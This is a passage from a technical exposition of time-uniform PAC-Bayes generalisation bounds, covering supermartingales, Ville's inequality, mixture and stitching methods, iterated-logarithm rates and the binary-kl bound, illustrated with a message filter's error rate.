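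The same paper includes a simulation of 3,000 runs of Gaussian data with no effect. The supermartingale, an average of exponential processes over a grid of λ values, reached 10 in 6.1% of the runs and 20 in 2.7%, below Ville's limits of 10% and 5%.

### From one supermartingale per predictor to a PAC-Bayes bound

Chugg and colleagues combine Ville's inequality with the tools of the fixed-time proof in four steps. They find a supermartingale for each predictor, average these supermartingales over the prior, apply the change of measure, and apply Ville's inequality.

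Their main theorem starts from a process P_t(θ) for each predictor θ, such as λM_t(θ) − λ²t/8 for losses between 0 and 1. Suppose that

exp(P_t(θ)) ≤ N_t(θ) at every t,

where N_t(θ) is a nonnegative supermartingale whose initial mean is at most 1. All these supermartingales must share one filtration. Fix a prior ν before the data arrive. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t and for every posterior ρ,

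E_ρ[P_t(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ).

The theorem also allows reverse submartingales in place of the N_t(θ), an option that matters for bounds stated through the binary KL divergence.

The assumption supplies the supermartingale for each predictor, so the proof begins with the average over the prior, N_t(ν) = E_ν[N_t(θ)]. This average is again a supermartingale, because

E[N_t(ν) | F_{t−1}] = E_ν[E[N_t(θ) | F_{t−1}]] ≤ E_ν[N_{t−1}(θ)] = N_{t−1}(ν).

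The first equality swaps the order of the averages over data and predictors. Fubini's theorem allows this because the integrand is nonnegative and ν does not depend on the data. The inequality holds because each N_t(θ) is a supermartingale. The same swap at time 0 shows that N_0(ν) has mean at most 1.

The change-of-measure formula then applies at each t, for whatever data have arrived. For every posterior,

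E_ρ[P_t(θ)] − KL(ρ‖ν) ≤ log E_ν[exp(P_t(θ))] ≤ log N_t(ν).

This step uses only the fact that no posterior gives a value above the left-hand side of the formula. This fact also holds for unbounded functions, as long as the averages exist. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, N_t(ν) stays below 1/δ at every t. Taking logarithms gives the theorem.

As in the fixed-time proof, the random condition does not involve the posterior, and now it does not involve a chosen sample size either. The company can therefore retrain after every message, use a new posterior ρ_t each time, and even choose the sample size in hindsight. If the risk is constant and the company keeps the same posterior, it can report the smallest upper bound so far, still with failure probability δ.

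This statement holds even at a time chosen in hindsight because it bounds a probability. A bound on an expectation would not hold at such a time. The double-or-nothing gambler has at most one pound on average at any stopping time. But the gambler's fortune peaks at 2^k pounds with probability 1/2^{k+1}, so each k contributes half a pound to the expected peak, which is infinite. *Information on trajectories* covers the general case and calls the excess a "peeking penalty".

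The paper also distinguishes between the inequality failing for at least one posterior and failing for the posterior that the company uses. The usual proof treats these as one event. The first happens exactly when the average N_t(ν) reaches 1/δ. The inequality may still hold then for the company's posterior, because that posterior can be far from the reweighted prior that maximises the left-hand side. The company's bound therefore fails less often than N_t(ν) reaches 1/δ, unless the company uses the reweighted prior at every step.

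### What goes wrong if the prior depends on the data

The fixed-time proof needs a prior that does not depend on the data in order to swap two averages. Chugg and colleagues point out that the time-uniform proof needs such a prior in two places, for the initial mean and for the supermartingale property.

Suppose that 100 gamblers each start with one pound and bet everything they have on each toss of their own fair coin. With an equal-weights prior, N_t(ν) is their average fortune, which has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After five tosses, each gambler has 32 pounds with probability 1/32 and nothing otherwise. The chance that at least one has 32 pounds is 1 − (31/32)^100, or about 96%. If an analyst waited until then to choose the prior and put all its weight on a winner, N_5(ν) would be 32 whenever there was a winner, so its chance of reaching 20 would be about 96% instead of at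 most 5%.

With the equal-weights prior, the analyst may still put the whole posterior on the winner, but the KL divergence is then log 100 = 4.6. The winner's log fortune minus the divergence is 3.5 − 4.6 = −1.1, well below log 20 = 3.0. Subtracting the KL divergence corrects for choosing the luckiest of 100 gamblers. The prior may also be learned from earlier data if the bound starts after those data.

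### Sub-ψ processes

The theorem requires a nonnegative supermartingale for each predictor. M_t(θ) is a martingale, but it can be negative. Its exponential, exp(λM_t(θ)), is always positive but tends to grow because the exponential function is convex. An analyst must therefore subtract enough in the exponent to cancel that growth.

Howard and colleagues put this requirement into a general definition. Let S_t be a process whose deviations we want to bound, let V_t ≥ 0 be a running measure of its variability, and let ψ be a function on an interval [0, λ_max). The pair (S_t, V_t) is a sub-ψ process if, for every λ in the interval, some supermartingale L_t(λ) starts at 1 or less and satisfies

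exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t) ≤ L_t(λ) at every t.

In many examples the left-hand side is a supermartingale, so L_t(λ) can equal it. The paper calls V_t "intrinsic time" because it may advance by a different amount at each step.

Fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1 illustrate the role of ψ. For one toss X, the mean of exp(λX) is cosh λ. With V_t = t, choosing ψ(λ) = log cosh λ cancels this growth exactly, so the exponential process is a martingale. The simpler choice ψ(λ) = λ²/2 subtracts slightly more, because cosh λ ≤ exp(λ²/2), so the process is a supermartingale.

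If (S_t(θ), V_t(θ)) is sub-ψ for every predictor, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every t and for every ρ,

E_ρ[S_t(θ)] ≤ (ψ(λ)/λ) E_ρ[V_t(θ)] + (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ))/λ.

The three bounds below all take S_t(θ) = M_t(θ) and differ in V_t and ψ.

### Sub-Gaussian losses and Catoni's bound

A loss is σ_i-sub-Gaussian given the past if

E[exp(s(f(Z_i, θ) − μ_i(θ))) | F_{i−1}] ≤ exp(s²σ_i²/2) for every number s.

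Its tails are then no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_i. Here V_t = Σσ_i² and ψ(λ) = λ²/2. By Hoeffding's lemma, a loss between 0 and H is H/2-sub-Gaussian. For losses between 0 and 1, dividing by t gives

E_ρ[R_t(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t(θ)] + λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ))/(λt),

where R_t(θ) is the average conditional risk over the first t steps.

This is Catoni's bound with λ measured per message. In the first section's example, the company used λ = 200 for 1,000 messages, or 0.2 per message, and the margin for the single best filter was 6.3 percentage points. The time-uniform bound gives the same margin at 1,000 messages. For a posterior with the same divergence, it also gives 10.1 points at 500 messages and 4.4 at 2,000, and all three margins hold simultaneously with 95% probability.

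A bound on a single martingale at one fixed time can also be extended to every time without increasing the probability that it fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, a martingale that starts at 0 and has steps between −1 and 1 has at most a 1.1% chance of being at 30 or higher after 100 steps. David Blackwell proved in a 1997 paper that the chance of such a martingale ever reaching the line 15 + 0.15t is also at most 1.1%. The line is at 30 when t = 100, so Blackwell's theorem implies Hoeffding's bound at that time. Howard and colleagues show that many other exponential inequalities have similar time-uniform versions.

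A single λ suits only some sample sizes because the term λ/8 does not shrink as the sample grows. The next section covers ways to vary λ over time.

### The martingale Bernstein bound

The λ²/8 subtracted under Hoeffding's lemma is far larger than necessary for a filter that rarely fails. With a constant 1% failure rate and λ = 0.2, the factor exp(λD_i(θ) − λ²/8) has a mean of about 0.995. The supermartingale's expected value therefore falls from 1 to about 0.008 after 1,000 messages, and the process is much less likely to reach 1/δ than Ville's inequality allows.

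Using the conditional variance reduces this loss. The previous section showed that, if |D_i(θ)| ≤ K and 0 < λ ≤ 1/K, each new message multiplies exp(λM_t(θ) − (e − 2)λ²V_t(θ)) by a factor whose conditional mean is at most 1. This process is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and the theorem applies to its logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every t and for every ρ,

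E_ρ[Σ D_i(θ)] ≤ (e − 2)λ E_ρ[Σ E[D_i(θ)² | F_{i−1}]] + (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ))/λ,

with both sums running from i = 1 to t. Chugg and colleagues give this bound for general martingale difference sequences, but their printed Corollary 6.6 omits the average over ρ in both sums.

This is the fixed-time Bernstein bound of Seldin and colleagues before they introduced their grid of λ values, except that it has log(1/δ) instead of log(2/δ) because it bounds only one direction. In the previous section's example of 10,000 messages, λ = 1/3 gives a margin of 0.48 points, compared with 0.88 points from the earlier union bound over all t. However, the union bound could use a different λ for each t, whereas the supermartingale here has only one.

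*Information on trajectories* shows that replacing (e − 2)λ² with λ²/(2(1 − λK/3)) gives another supermartingale for any λ below 3/K. The new ψ is smaller than the previous one when λ is less than about 0.91/K, and it lowers the margin in the example to 0.43 points. Both forms bound deviations in one direction, so they need only an upper limit on the D_i(θ). For unbounded losses, Chugg and colleagues prove a version that instead requires a limit on how fast the conditional moments grow. They believe this version is new even for a fixed sample size.

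### A bound that uses observed squared losses

The company does not observe the conditional variance, so the "unexpected Bernstein" inequality uses the squares of the observed losses instead. It is called "unexpected" because these squares are not inside an expectation. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj introduced it to PAC-Bayes in 2019, building on an inequality that Fan and colleagues published in 2015.

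For losses between 0 and 1 and 0 < λ < 1, the derivation starts from the fact that (log(1 + y) − y)/y² increases with y. Set y = −λx for a loss x. Since y is at least −λ,

log(1 − λx) ≥ −λx − ψ(λ)x², where ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ.

Exponentiate, put x = f(Z_i, θ) and take the expectation given the past:

E[exp(−λf(Z_i, θ) − ψ(λ)f(Z_i, θ)²) | F_{i−1}] ≤ 1 − λμ_i(θ) ≤ exp(−λμ_i(θ)).

Multiplying both sides by exp(λμ_i(θ)) gives a factor with conditional mean at most 1. The product of these factors is a supermartingale with V_t(θ) = Σ f(Z_i, θ)², and so

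E_ρ[R_t(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t(θ)] + (ψ(λ)/(λt)) E_ρ[Σ f(Z_i, θ)²] + (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

The company can calculate everything on the right. For a 0/1 loss, squaring changes nothing, and the bound simplifies to

E_ρ[R_t(θ)] ≤ (−log(1 − λ)/λ) E_ρ[R̂_t(θ)] + (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

The table compares the three bounds for an observed error of 1%, again with KL(ρ‖ν) = 5 and δ = 0.05. Each λ is a good choice for about 10,000 messages, and the bound in each row holds for all sample sizes simultaneously.

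| Bound | What it needs besides losses in [0,1] | Margin at 1,000 messages | Margin at 10,000 | Margin at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, λ = 0.08 | nothing | 11.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Bernstein with e − 2, λ = 1/3 | conditional variance of 0.01 per step | 2.6 points | 0.48 points | 0.26 points |
| Unexpected Bernstein, λ = 1/3 | nothing | 2.6 points | 0.46 points | 0.24 points |

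For a filter that rarely fails, the observed squared losses work about as well as a known variance. They also do better than the previous section's method of replacing the variance by the unknown risk, which gives 0.63 points at 10,000 messages with the same λ. But when a filter fails often, its average squared loss can be much larger than its variance, because the squares are measured from zero rather than from the mean. A filter that fails 90% of the time has an average squared loss of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09, so the Bernstein bound with a known variance is much tighter.

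### Losses without an upper limit

Some losses have no upper limit, such as the amount of money that a missed fraud costs. For nonnegative losses, Chugg and colleagues use the inequality e^{−x} ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for all x ≥ 0. It shows that

exp(λM_t(θ) − (λ²/2) Σ E[f(Z_i, θ)² | F_{i−1}])

is a supermartingale for every λ > 0, provided that the conditional second moments are finite. Rare, very large losses make the observed total exceed its conditional mean, whereas the bound concerns the opposite error, an observed total that is too low.

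Maxime Haddouche and Benjamin Guedj concurrently used Ville's inequality for PAC-Bayes bounds, in work published in 2023. They applied it to a 2008 supermartingale from Bercu and Touati that combines observed squared deviations with conditional variances, and obtained a time-uniform bound for unbounded losses. They also gave a time-uniform form of Catoni's bound. The theorem of Chugg and colleagues includes both results as special cases.

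### What takes the place of independence

These bounds require a condition on the next loss given the past. Like the fixed-time martingale bounds, they do not require independent messages, because each proof conditions on the past one step at a time.

A 0/1 loss always meets this condition because its range is bounded, even if fraudsters write each message after studying the filter's earlier mistakes. For a sub-Gaussian loss, the analyst must know a σ_i that is valid at step i whatever has happened before, which can be a strong assumption if the stream's volatility may suddenly rise. The record may also contain more than the labelled messages, such as customer complaints, as long as the condition holds given all of it.

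The bounds also require predictable losses, which means that the company must fix the loss function for step t before message t arrives. The company can still change how it scores errors over time. A predictor θ may even be a learning rule that updates its filter after each message, provided that it classifies each message before learning from it. If the rule trained on each message before being scored on it, its conditional risk would measure performance on messages it had already seen, and a low bound would be little evidence of good performance on new ones.

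Chugg and colleagues warn that a bound that makes no assumptions about the data can be valid but meaningless when the data are badly behaved. Suppose a fault in the company's system delivers one randomly chosen message and then repeats it forever. A filter that classifies this message correctly has an observed error of zero and, from the second step on, a conditional risk of zero. The bound on its average conditional risk holds and shrinks as the copies accumulate, even if the filter would misclassify 30% of new messages from the original source.

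## What does validity at every time cost?

Chugg and colleagues state that their supermartingale bounds are as tight as the fixed-time originals. This is correct when both use the same λ, because the formulas are then identical. But a company that knows its final sample size can choose the λ that suits it. If the company instead keeps checking results as data arrive, it needs a bound that works well at many sample sizes, and no single λ provides one. Most of the loss of tightness from requiring validity at every time comes from having to work around this limitation.

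### The same margin at one sample size

For losses between 0 and 1, and with λ measured per message, the margin in Catoni's bound is λ/8 + L/(λt), where L = KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ). The best λ for t messages is √(8L/t), which gives a margin of √(L/(2t)). If KL(ρ‖ν) = 5 and δ = 0.05, then L is 8.0, and for 10,000 messages the best λ is 0.08 and the margin is 2.0 percentage points.

The time-uniform bound with the same λ matches this, so if the company cares about only one sample size and can name it beforehand, requiring validity at every time doesn't loosen the bound.

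At sample sizes other than the planned one, the margin is wider than the best fixed-time margin. If the actual sample is r times the planned one, it is wider by a factor of (√r + 1/√r)/2. Missing the planned size by a factor of two in either direction widens the margin by 6%, and missing it by a factor of ten widens it by 74%. In the previous section, λ = 0.08 gave margins of 11.0 points at 1,000 messages and 1.1 points at 100,000, while the best λ for each size gives 6.3 and 0.63. Choosing a new λ at each look does not solve this, because the retuned bounds need not all hold simultaneously, as the first section showed.

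### Averaging over λ

The company can average the supermartingales for different values of λ instead of choosing one λ. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. If losses are between 0 and 1 and V_t = t/4, then exp(λM_t(θ) − λ²V_t/2) is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 for every real λ. Averaging it over any distribution of λ fixed in advance gives another such supermartingale, for the same reason that averaging over the prior does.

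A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance β makes the average easy to calculate. Dropping the subscripts, it is

∫ exp(λM − λ²V/2) · (2πβ)^(−1/2) exp(−λ²/(2β)) dλ.

Let s = 1 + βV. Completing the square turns the total exponent into

βM²/(2s) − (s/(2β))(λ − βM/s)².

The first term does not involve λ. The second is the exponent of a normal density with variance β/s, so integrating it leaves a factor of 1/√s. The average is therefore

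(1/√s) exp(βM²/(2s)).

Its logarithm can serve as the process P_t(θ) in the main theorem of the previous section. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every t and for every ρ,

(β/(2s_t)) E_ρ[M_t(θ)²] ≤ KL(ρ‖ν) + log(1/δ) + ½ log s_t.

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

M_t(ρ)² ≤ (2s_t/β)(KL(ρ‖ν) + log(√s_t/δ)).

Dividing the square root of the right-hand side by t gives the margin. In the example, β = 0.08² = 0.0064 is a natural choice, since it makes values of λ around 0.08 typical. At 10,000 messages, s_t is 17 and the margin is 2.2 points. Because the normal distribution includes negative values of λ, this bound limits deviations in both directions. Averaging over positive values alone lowers the margin to about 2.15 points.

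The choice of β matters much less than the choice of a single λ. Making β ten times larger gives 2.3 points at 10,000 messages, and making it ten times smaller gives 2.6. Howard and colleagues recommend tuning a mixture for a sample size at the low end of the plausible range, because the bound worsens slowly beyond that size. For a single martingale and a 5% failure probability, their normal-mixture boundary is 3.0 standard deviations wide at the sample size it is tuned for, and 3.6 at a sample 100 times larger.

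Averaging also helps when the company doesn't know the KL divergence in advance. The margin of 2.0 points is for a company that guessed a divergence of 5 and so set λ = 0.08. If the posterior's divergence is instead 50, that λ gives a margin of 7.6 points at 10,000 messages. Averaging gives 5.4 points, close to the 5.1 from the best λ.

The fixed-time margin of 2.0 points is therefore a demanding benchmark. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, give a fixed-time bound that needs no such guess. They group the possible outcomes by divergence, rounded up to a whole number, choose the best λ for each group, and divide δ among the groups. For losses between 0 and 1, this adds log(eπ²(KL(ρ‖ν) + 1)²/6) to L. With a divergence of 5, the added term is 5.1 and the margin at 10,000 messages is 2.6 points, which is wider than the mixture bound's margin even though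 the mixture bound holds at all times. Not knowing the posterior beforehand therefore accounts for part of the extra width that seems to come from continual checking.

### A missing factor of 2

The mixture bound that Chugg and colleagues print as Corollary 4.3 is smaller than the one above. In the notation used here, it is

M_t(ρ)² ≤ (s_t/β)(KL(ρ‖ν) + log(s_t/δ)).

Their appendix completes the square correctly but then loses a 2 when substituting back, so exp(βM²/(2s)) becomes exp(βM²/s).

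The printed inequality is false in general. For a single predictor, where the divergence is zero, it is the correct bound with √δ in place of δ. Suppose a filter fails on each message with probability ½ and β is small. The mixture then barely overshoots the target and falls to zero on paths that never reach it, so Ville's inequality is almost an equality. With δ = 0.05, the total M_t leaves the printed limits in either direction with probability close to √0.05, or 22%. By symmetry, it crosses the upper limit with probability at least about 11%, which exceeds the allowed 5%.

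The correction changes a comparison with a fixed-time bound that David McAllester published in 1999, whose margin is √((KL(ρ‖ν) + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))). By choosing β so that s_n = n, Chugg and colleagues obtain a margin smaller by a factor of √2. With the missing 2 restored, the margin is

√((KL(ρ‖ν) + log(√n/δ))/(2(n − 1))).

The corrected bound improves on McAllester's only by halving the log n term. At 10,000 messages its margin is 2.5 points, compared with 2.9 for McAllester's bound and 2.1 for the printed formula. Their time-uniform version of McAllester's bound, with margin √((KL(ρ‖ν) + log(t/δ))/t), still holds for t ≥ 4 after the correction, but its margin of 4.1 points is almost twice that of the mixture with β = 0.0064.

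### A union bound over every sample size

The union bound over time needs no supermartingale. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give sample size n a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²), which adds 2 log(πn/√6) to L. At 10,000 messages the added term is 18.9, and the margin is 3.7 points. Using failure probabilities of δ/(n log²(6n)), which shrink more slowly, reduces the added term to 14.0 and the margin to 3.3 points.

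The main reason to prefer a supermartingale, where one exists, is its smaller margin, and the reduction is substantial at practical sample sizes. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that supermartingales reduce the margin by only a logarithmic factor, and that their main advantage is in handling dependent data. But the fixed-time martingale bounds of Seldin and colleagues already allow dependence, and they still do after a union bound over time.

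### Changing λ from step to step

Another option is to use a different λ_i for each message. The proof still works if λ_i is predictable, because the factor exp(λ_iD_i(θ) − λ_i²/8) still has a conditional mean of at most 1. The resulting bound is

Σ λ_i E_ρ[D_i(θ)] ≤ Σ λ_i²/8 + L.

If each predictor's conditional risk is constant, dividing by Σλ_i gives an upper bound on the average risk under ρ in terms of a weighted average of the losses. With λ_i = 2.56/√i, for example, the sum of the λ_i grows like √t and the sum of their squares grows like log t, so the margin shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to (log t)/√t. At 10,000 messages, the margin is 3.2 points.

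If the risk changes, the same inequality bounds only a weighted average of the conditional risks. The weights here fall over time, so the early messages count most, though a company monitoring a live system would want more weight on recent ones. Chugg and colleagues therefore advise keeping λ constant in that case and using stitching to make the margin shrink.

### Stitching

In stitching, the analyst divides time into blocks of geometrically increasing length and uses a separately tuned bound in each. With doubling, block k runs from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1 messages. The analyst tunes λ_k for a sample of √2 · 2^k messages, the geometric middle of the block, and gives the block a failure probability of 6δ/(π²(k + 1)²). By Ville's inequality, the bound with λ_k holds at all times except with that probability, although the analyst uses it only inside block k. The failure probabilities add up to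 δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

Within a block, the actual sample size is never more than a factor of √2 from the size for which λ_k was tuned. By the formula for a mistimed λ, this widens the margin by at most 1.5%. The more important cost is the division of δ. It adds at most

2 log(log₂(2t)) + log(π²/6)

to L, which is 5.8 at 10,000 messages and 6.6 at a million. The union bound over every sample size adds 18.9 and 28.1. The difference arises because the first 10,000 sample sizes fall into only 14 blocks.

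Averaging over the same values of λ always gives a bound at least as tight as stitching does. Suppose the company gives λ_k a weight w_k and sums the weighted supermartingales. If the sum stays below 1/δ, then the supermartingale for λ_k stays below 1/(w_kδ), which is what stitching requires when block k has a failure probability of w_kδ. Howard and colleagues call the averaged version a discrete mixture. Its bound must be computed numerically, but they recommend their own stitched formula only for users who need a closed form.

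The table compares the margins, in percentage points, for KL(ρ‖ν) = 5 and δ = 0.05. Every row except the mixture assumes that the company guessed the divergence correctly when choosing λ. All rows use one prior throughout, since changing the prior during the stream adds a separate penalty.

| Method | Holds at | 1,000 messages | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time bound, best λ for each size | one size chosen in advance | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.63 |
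| Single λ = 0.08 | all sizes | 11.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Normal mixture, β = 0.0064 | all sizes | 8.3 | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| Stitching with doubling blocks | all sizes | 8.2 | 2.6 | 0.84 |
| λ_i = 2.56/√i | all sizes, if the risk is constant | 8.9 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Union bound over every size | all sizes | 10.6 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The differences are larger when measured in messages. To reach a margin of 2.0 points, the company needs 10,000 messages with the fixed-time bound, 12,500 with the mixture, about 17,700 with stitching and about 37,000 with the union bound. The company can therefore look at its results whenever it likes if it uses the mixture and labels a quarter more messages than the fixed-time bound requires.

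### The law of the iterated logarithm

A theorem about random walks limits how much better any method could do in the long run. Let S_t be the sum of t independent steps from one distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The law of the iterated logarithm states that, with probability 1, the largest values of S_t keep returning to the neighbourhood of

√(2σ²t log log t).

More precisely, S_t exceeds 99% of this curve infinitely often and 101% of it only finitely often.

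The double logarithm comes from the number of times the sample doubles. Each time it doubles, about half the data are new, so the standardised sum has roughly one new chance to be unusually large. After t steps it has had about log₂ t chances. The largest of k independent standard normal values is typically around √(2 log k), and with k = log₂ t the square of this is of order log log t.

For a filter with a constant failure rate, the observed error on independent messages therefore falls below the true rate by nearly σ√(2 log log t/t) again and again. This is why the retuned fixed-time margin, which shrinks like 1/√t, eventually fails. But log log t grows slowly, from 2.2 at 10,000 messages to 2.6 at a million and 3.0 at a billion.

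Stitching attains this rate up to constants, but the normal mixture does not. The best λ for t messages is of order 1/√t, and the normal distribution puts only about 1/√t of its weight on values that small. The logarithm of this fraction adds about ½ log t to L. The coin-betting bounds have an extra term of similar size. Howard and colleagues prove that every mixture whose density is continuous and positive around zero has a boundary for M_t that grows like √(t log t).

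### A PAC-Bayes bound at the iterated-logarithm rate

To get the faster rate, an analyst can use a density that puts much more weight near zero. Balsubramani (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, a paper first posted in 2015, draws λ from the density

1/(|λ| log²(1/|λ|)) for 0 < |λ| ≤ e⁻².

Under this density, the values of λ within a factor of two of the best one have a total weight of order 1/(log t)². The logarithm of that weight contributes only about 2 log log t.

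Seldin and colleagues had needed a grid because the best λ depends on the posterior. In a time-uniform bound it also depends on the random time at which the bound might fail. Balsubramani's idea was that one average over λ could deal with both. For martingales whose steps never exceed e² in size, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

|M_t(ρ)| ≤ √(6(e − 2)V_t(ρ) · (2 log log(3(e − 2)V_t(ρ)/|M_t(ρ)|) + log(2/δ) + KL(ρ‖ν)))

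at every t after a starting time that depends on ρ. Here V_t(ρ) is the average conditional variance total from the Bernstein bound. Since M_t(ρ) is on both sides, the analyst solves for it numerically.

The bound holds only once enough variance has accumulated. For steps no larger than 1, it helps to multiply the martingale by e² before applying the theorem, so that the bound starts when V_t(ρ) reaches about 3.5(KL(ρ‖ν) + log(4/δ)). For a filter with a 1% failure rate and a divergence of 5, that happens after about 3,250 messages. At 10,000 messages the margin is 0.69 points, compared with 0.63 for the fixed-time Bernstein bound of Seldin and colleagues, so validity at all later times adds only 0.06 points to the margin here.

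Balsubramani calls the result optimal, which is true of the rate but not of the constant. For large t, the leading term under the square root is 8.6 V_t log log V_t, compared with 2 V_t log log V_t in the law of the iterated logarithm, so the margin is about twice as wide as that law requires.

### Why no method can beat this rate

The law of the iterated logarithm describes sample averages, but in many models its rate also limits every other estimator. Roger Farrell proved this for one class of models, exponential families, in 1964. *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation* (Duchi and Haque, 2024) proves it for a much wider range. Suppose a method estimates a parameter from independent data and, whatever the parameter's true value, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that for every n the estimate from the first n observations is within w(n) of that value. Then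 w(n) is at least a constant times √(log log n/n) for infinitely many n.

Their proof turns estimation into an endless series of tests. For a failure rate, it begins with a set of possible rates, one for each infinite sequence of binary digits v₁, v₂, …:

θ(v) = θ₀ + 2r(v₁/3 + v₂/9 + v₃/27 + …).

Two rates whose sequences first differ at digit k are at least r/3^k apart and at most three times that. A correct estimate therefore determines the first k digits once the margin is below half of r/3^k. An estimator that is correct at all times must eventually identify every digit.

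Let n_k be the sample size at which the margin first becomes that small. Rates that agree up to digit k − 1 are so close that n_k messages provide only limited evidence about digit k. Given that the earlier digits are right, any test of digit k errs with probability of at least ¼ exp(−c n_k/9^k), averaged over the possible rates, for some constant c. These error probabilities must have a finite sum, because the chance of ever making a mistake is at most δ. The sum of 1/k is infinite, so the exponential must be below 1/k for infinitely many k. For those k,

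n_k > 9^k (log k)/c.

Just before n_k messages have arrived, the margin is still at least half of r/3^k, which is of order √(log k/n_k). Since k is of order log n_k, this is of order √(log log n_k/n_k). The explicit constant in the paper appears to be three times too large, because one step treats sequences that share k − 1 digits as if they shared k. This does not change the order of the lower bound.

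Duchi and Haque also show that a simple method attains this order. The analyst computes an estimate only when the sample size is a power of two, divides δ among those occasions, and keeps the old estimate in between. The method needs no supermartingale, but it ignores up to half of the data and requires a parameter that stays constant. In the running example, it gives a margin of about 2.9 points at 10,000 messages.

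### Why a better rate can give a wider margin

The lower bound applies to infinitely many sample sizes but not to any particular one. A company that will label between 1,000 and a million messages has little reason to choose a method for its behaviour as t tends to infinity. In the running example, the normal mixture has a worse rate than stitching, yet its margin is narrower from just over 1,000 messages to more than a billion. The mixture's term, ½ log s_t, grows faster than the term stitching adds to L, but it starts much lower. At 10,000 messages it is 1.4, compared with 5.8 for stitching.

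Howard and colleagues find the same pattern when they tune several boundaries for the same early sample size. Their normal mixture stays below the stitched boundary over about three orders of magnitude. They observe that few experiments need a wider range. For instance, many online experiments run for at least a week, and very few last longer than 100 weeks.

Tuning their stitched formula to bring its leading coefficient near the best possible value makes the boundary wider at any practical t. The parameter η is the ratio between the lengths of successive blocks, and an exponent sets how quickly the blocks' shares of δ decline. With η = 2 and an exponent of 1.4, the coefficient of t log log t under the square root is 2.9 for steps of variance 1. Setting both parameters to 1.1 lowers it to 2.2, close to the ideal value of 2, but it also creates many more blocks and raises a constant added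 to L from 1.6 to 4.9. With L = 8.0, the boundary with the lower coefficient is 8% wider at t = 10,000 and becomes narrower than the other only when t has about 2,900 digits.

No refinement fully removes this trade-off. Howard and colleagues show that an exact mixture boundary for sub-Gaussian processes cannot be lowered everywhere without raising the probability that some process crosses it. An analyst can only choose, before the data arrive, at which sample sizes the margin should be narrow.

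## Can bounds stated through the binary KL divergence hold at every time?

Most of the margins in the previous section use only the range of the losses, so they are as wide for a filter that fails on 1% of messages as for one that fails on half. The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality is much tighter for rare failures, and it has no λ to tune. Making it hold at every sample size requires a different kind of martingale argument and stronger assumptions about the data, and the resulting bound is somewhat looser.

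### From a divergence to a failure rate

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the inequality for independent data in 2001. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a note first posted in 2004, tightened it to the following form. For losses between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

kl(E_ρ[R̂_n(θ)] ‖ E_ρ[R(θ)]) ≤ B, where B = (KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2√n/δ))/n.

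Earlier versions had 2n in place of 2√n. Maurer calculates that, for n = 10,000, replacing 2n with 2√n lowers a bound's guaranteed failure probability from 1/100 to below 1/10,000.

If p is the observed error, the upper bound on the failure rate is the largest q for which kl(p‖q) ≤ B. With no observed failures, kl(0‖q) = −log(1 − q), so the bound is 1 − e^(−B), which is just below B. This bound shrinks like 1/n, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. For KL(ρ‖ν) = 5, δ = 0.05 and no failures, the table compares it with the weaker bound p + √(B/2), which follows from Pinsker's inequality.

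| Messages | kl bound | Square-root bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.21% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.133% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.0144% | 0.85% |

For any other observed error, a computer finds q by trial. When p = 1% and n = 1,000, B = 0.0121. Since kl(0.01‖0.03) = 0.0092 is below B and kl(0.01‖0.04) = 0.0166 is above it, q lies between 3% and 4%. Narrowing the interval gives q = 3.41%.

The curvature of kl explains the fast rate. As a function of p, kl(p‖q) has value and slope zero at p = q, and its second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)). This is never below 4, which gives Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)². But when p < q, the second derivative is at least 1/q all the way from p to q, so kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q). Solving for q gives

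q ≤ p + √(2pB) + 2B.

The middle term shrinks like 1/√n and the last term like 1/n. The last term is larger when p < 2B, which in the example means fewer than about 24 failures in 1,000 messages. Alquier notes that many other PAC-Bayes bounds follow from this one in the same way, by using simpler estimates of the inverse of kl.

### Why the forward recipe fails

In the supermartingale bounds, each new message multiplies the process by one factor. The fixed-time kl proof instead uses exp(t kl(R̂_t(θ)‖R(θ))). This exponential does not split into one factor per message, because each new message changes the running mean R̂_t(θ), and the resulting change in the divergence depends on all the earlier losses.

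For a 0/1 loss and independent messages, the expected value of this exponential is

ξ(t) = Σ C(t, k) (k/t)^k (1 − k/t)^(t−k), summed over k from 0 to t,

which lies between √t and 2√t. Dividing by ξ(t) keeps the mean at 1 but does not produce a supermartingale. Tosses of a fair coin are enough to show this, with ξ(2) = 2.5 and ξ(3) = 2.89. After one head and one tail, the divergence from ½ is zero and the process stands at 1/2.5 = 0.400. After a third toss the share of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and in both cases the process stands at 1.185/2.89 = 0.410. It is certain to rise, whereas a supermartingale cannot rise on average.

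### Reading the stream backwards

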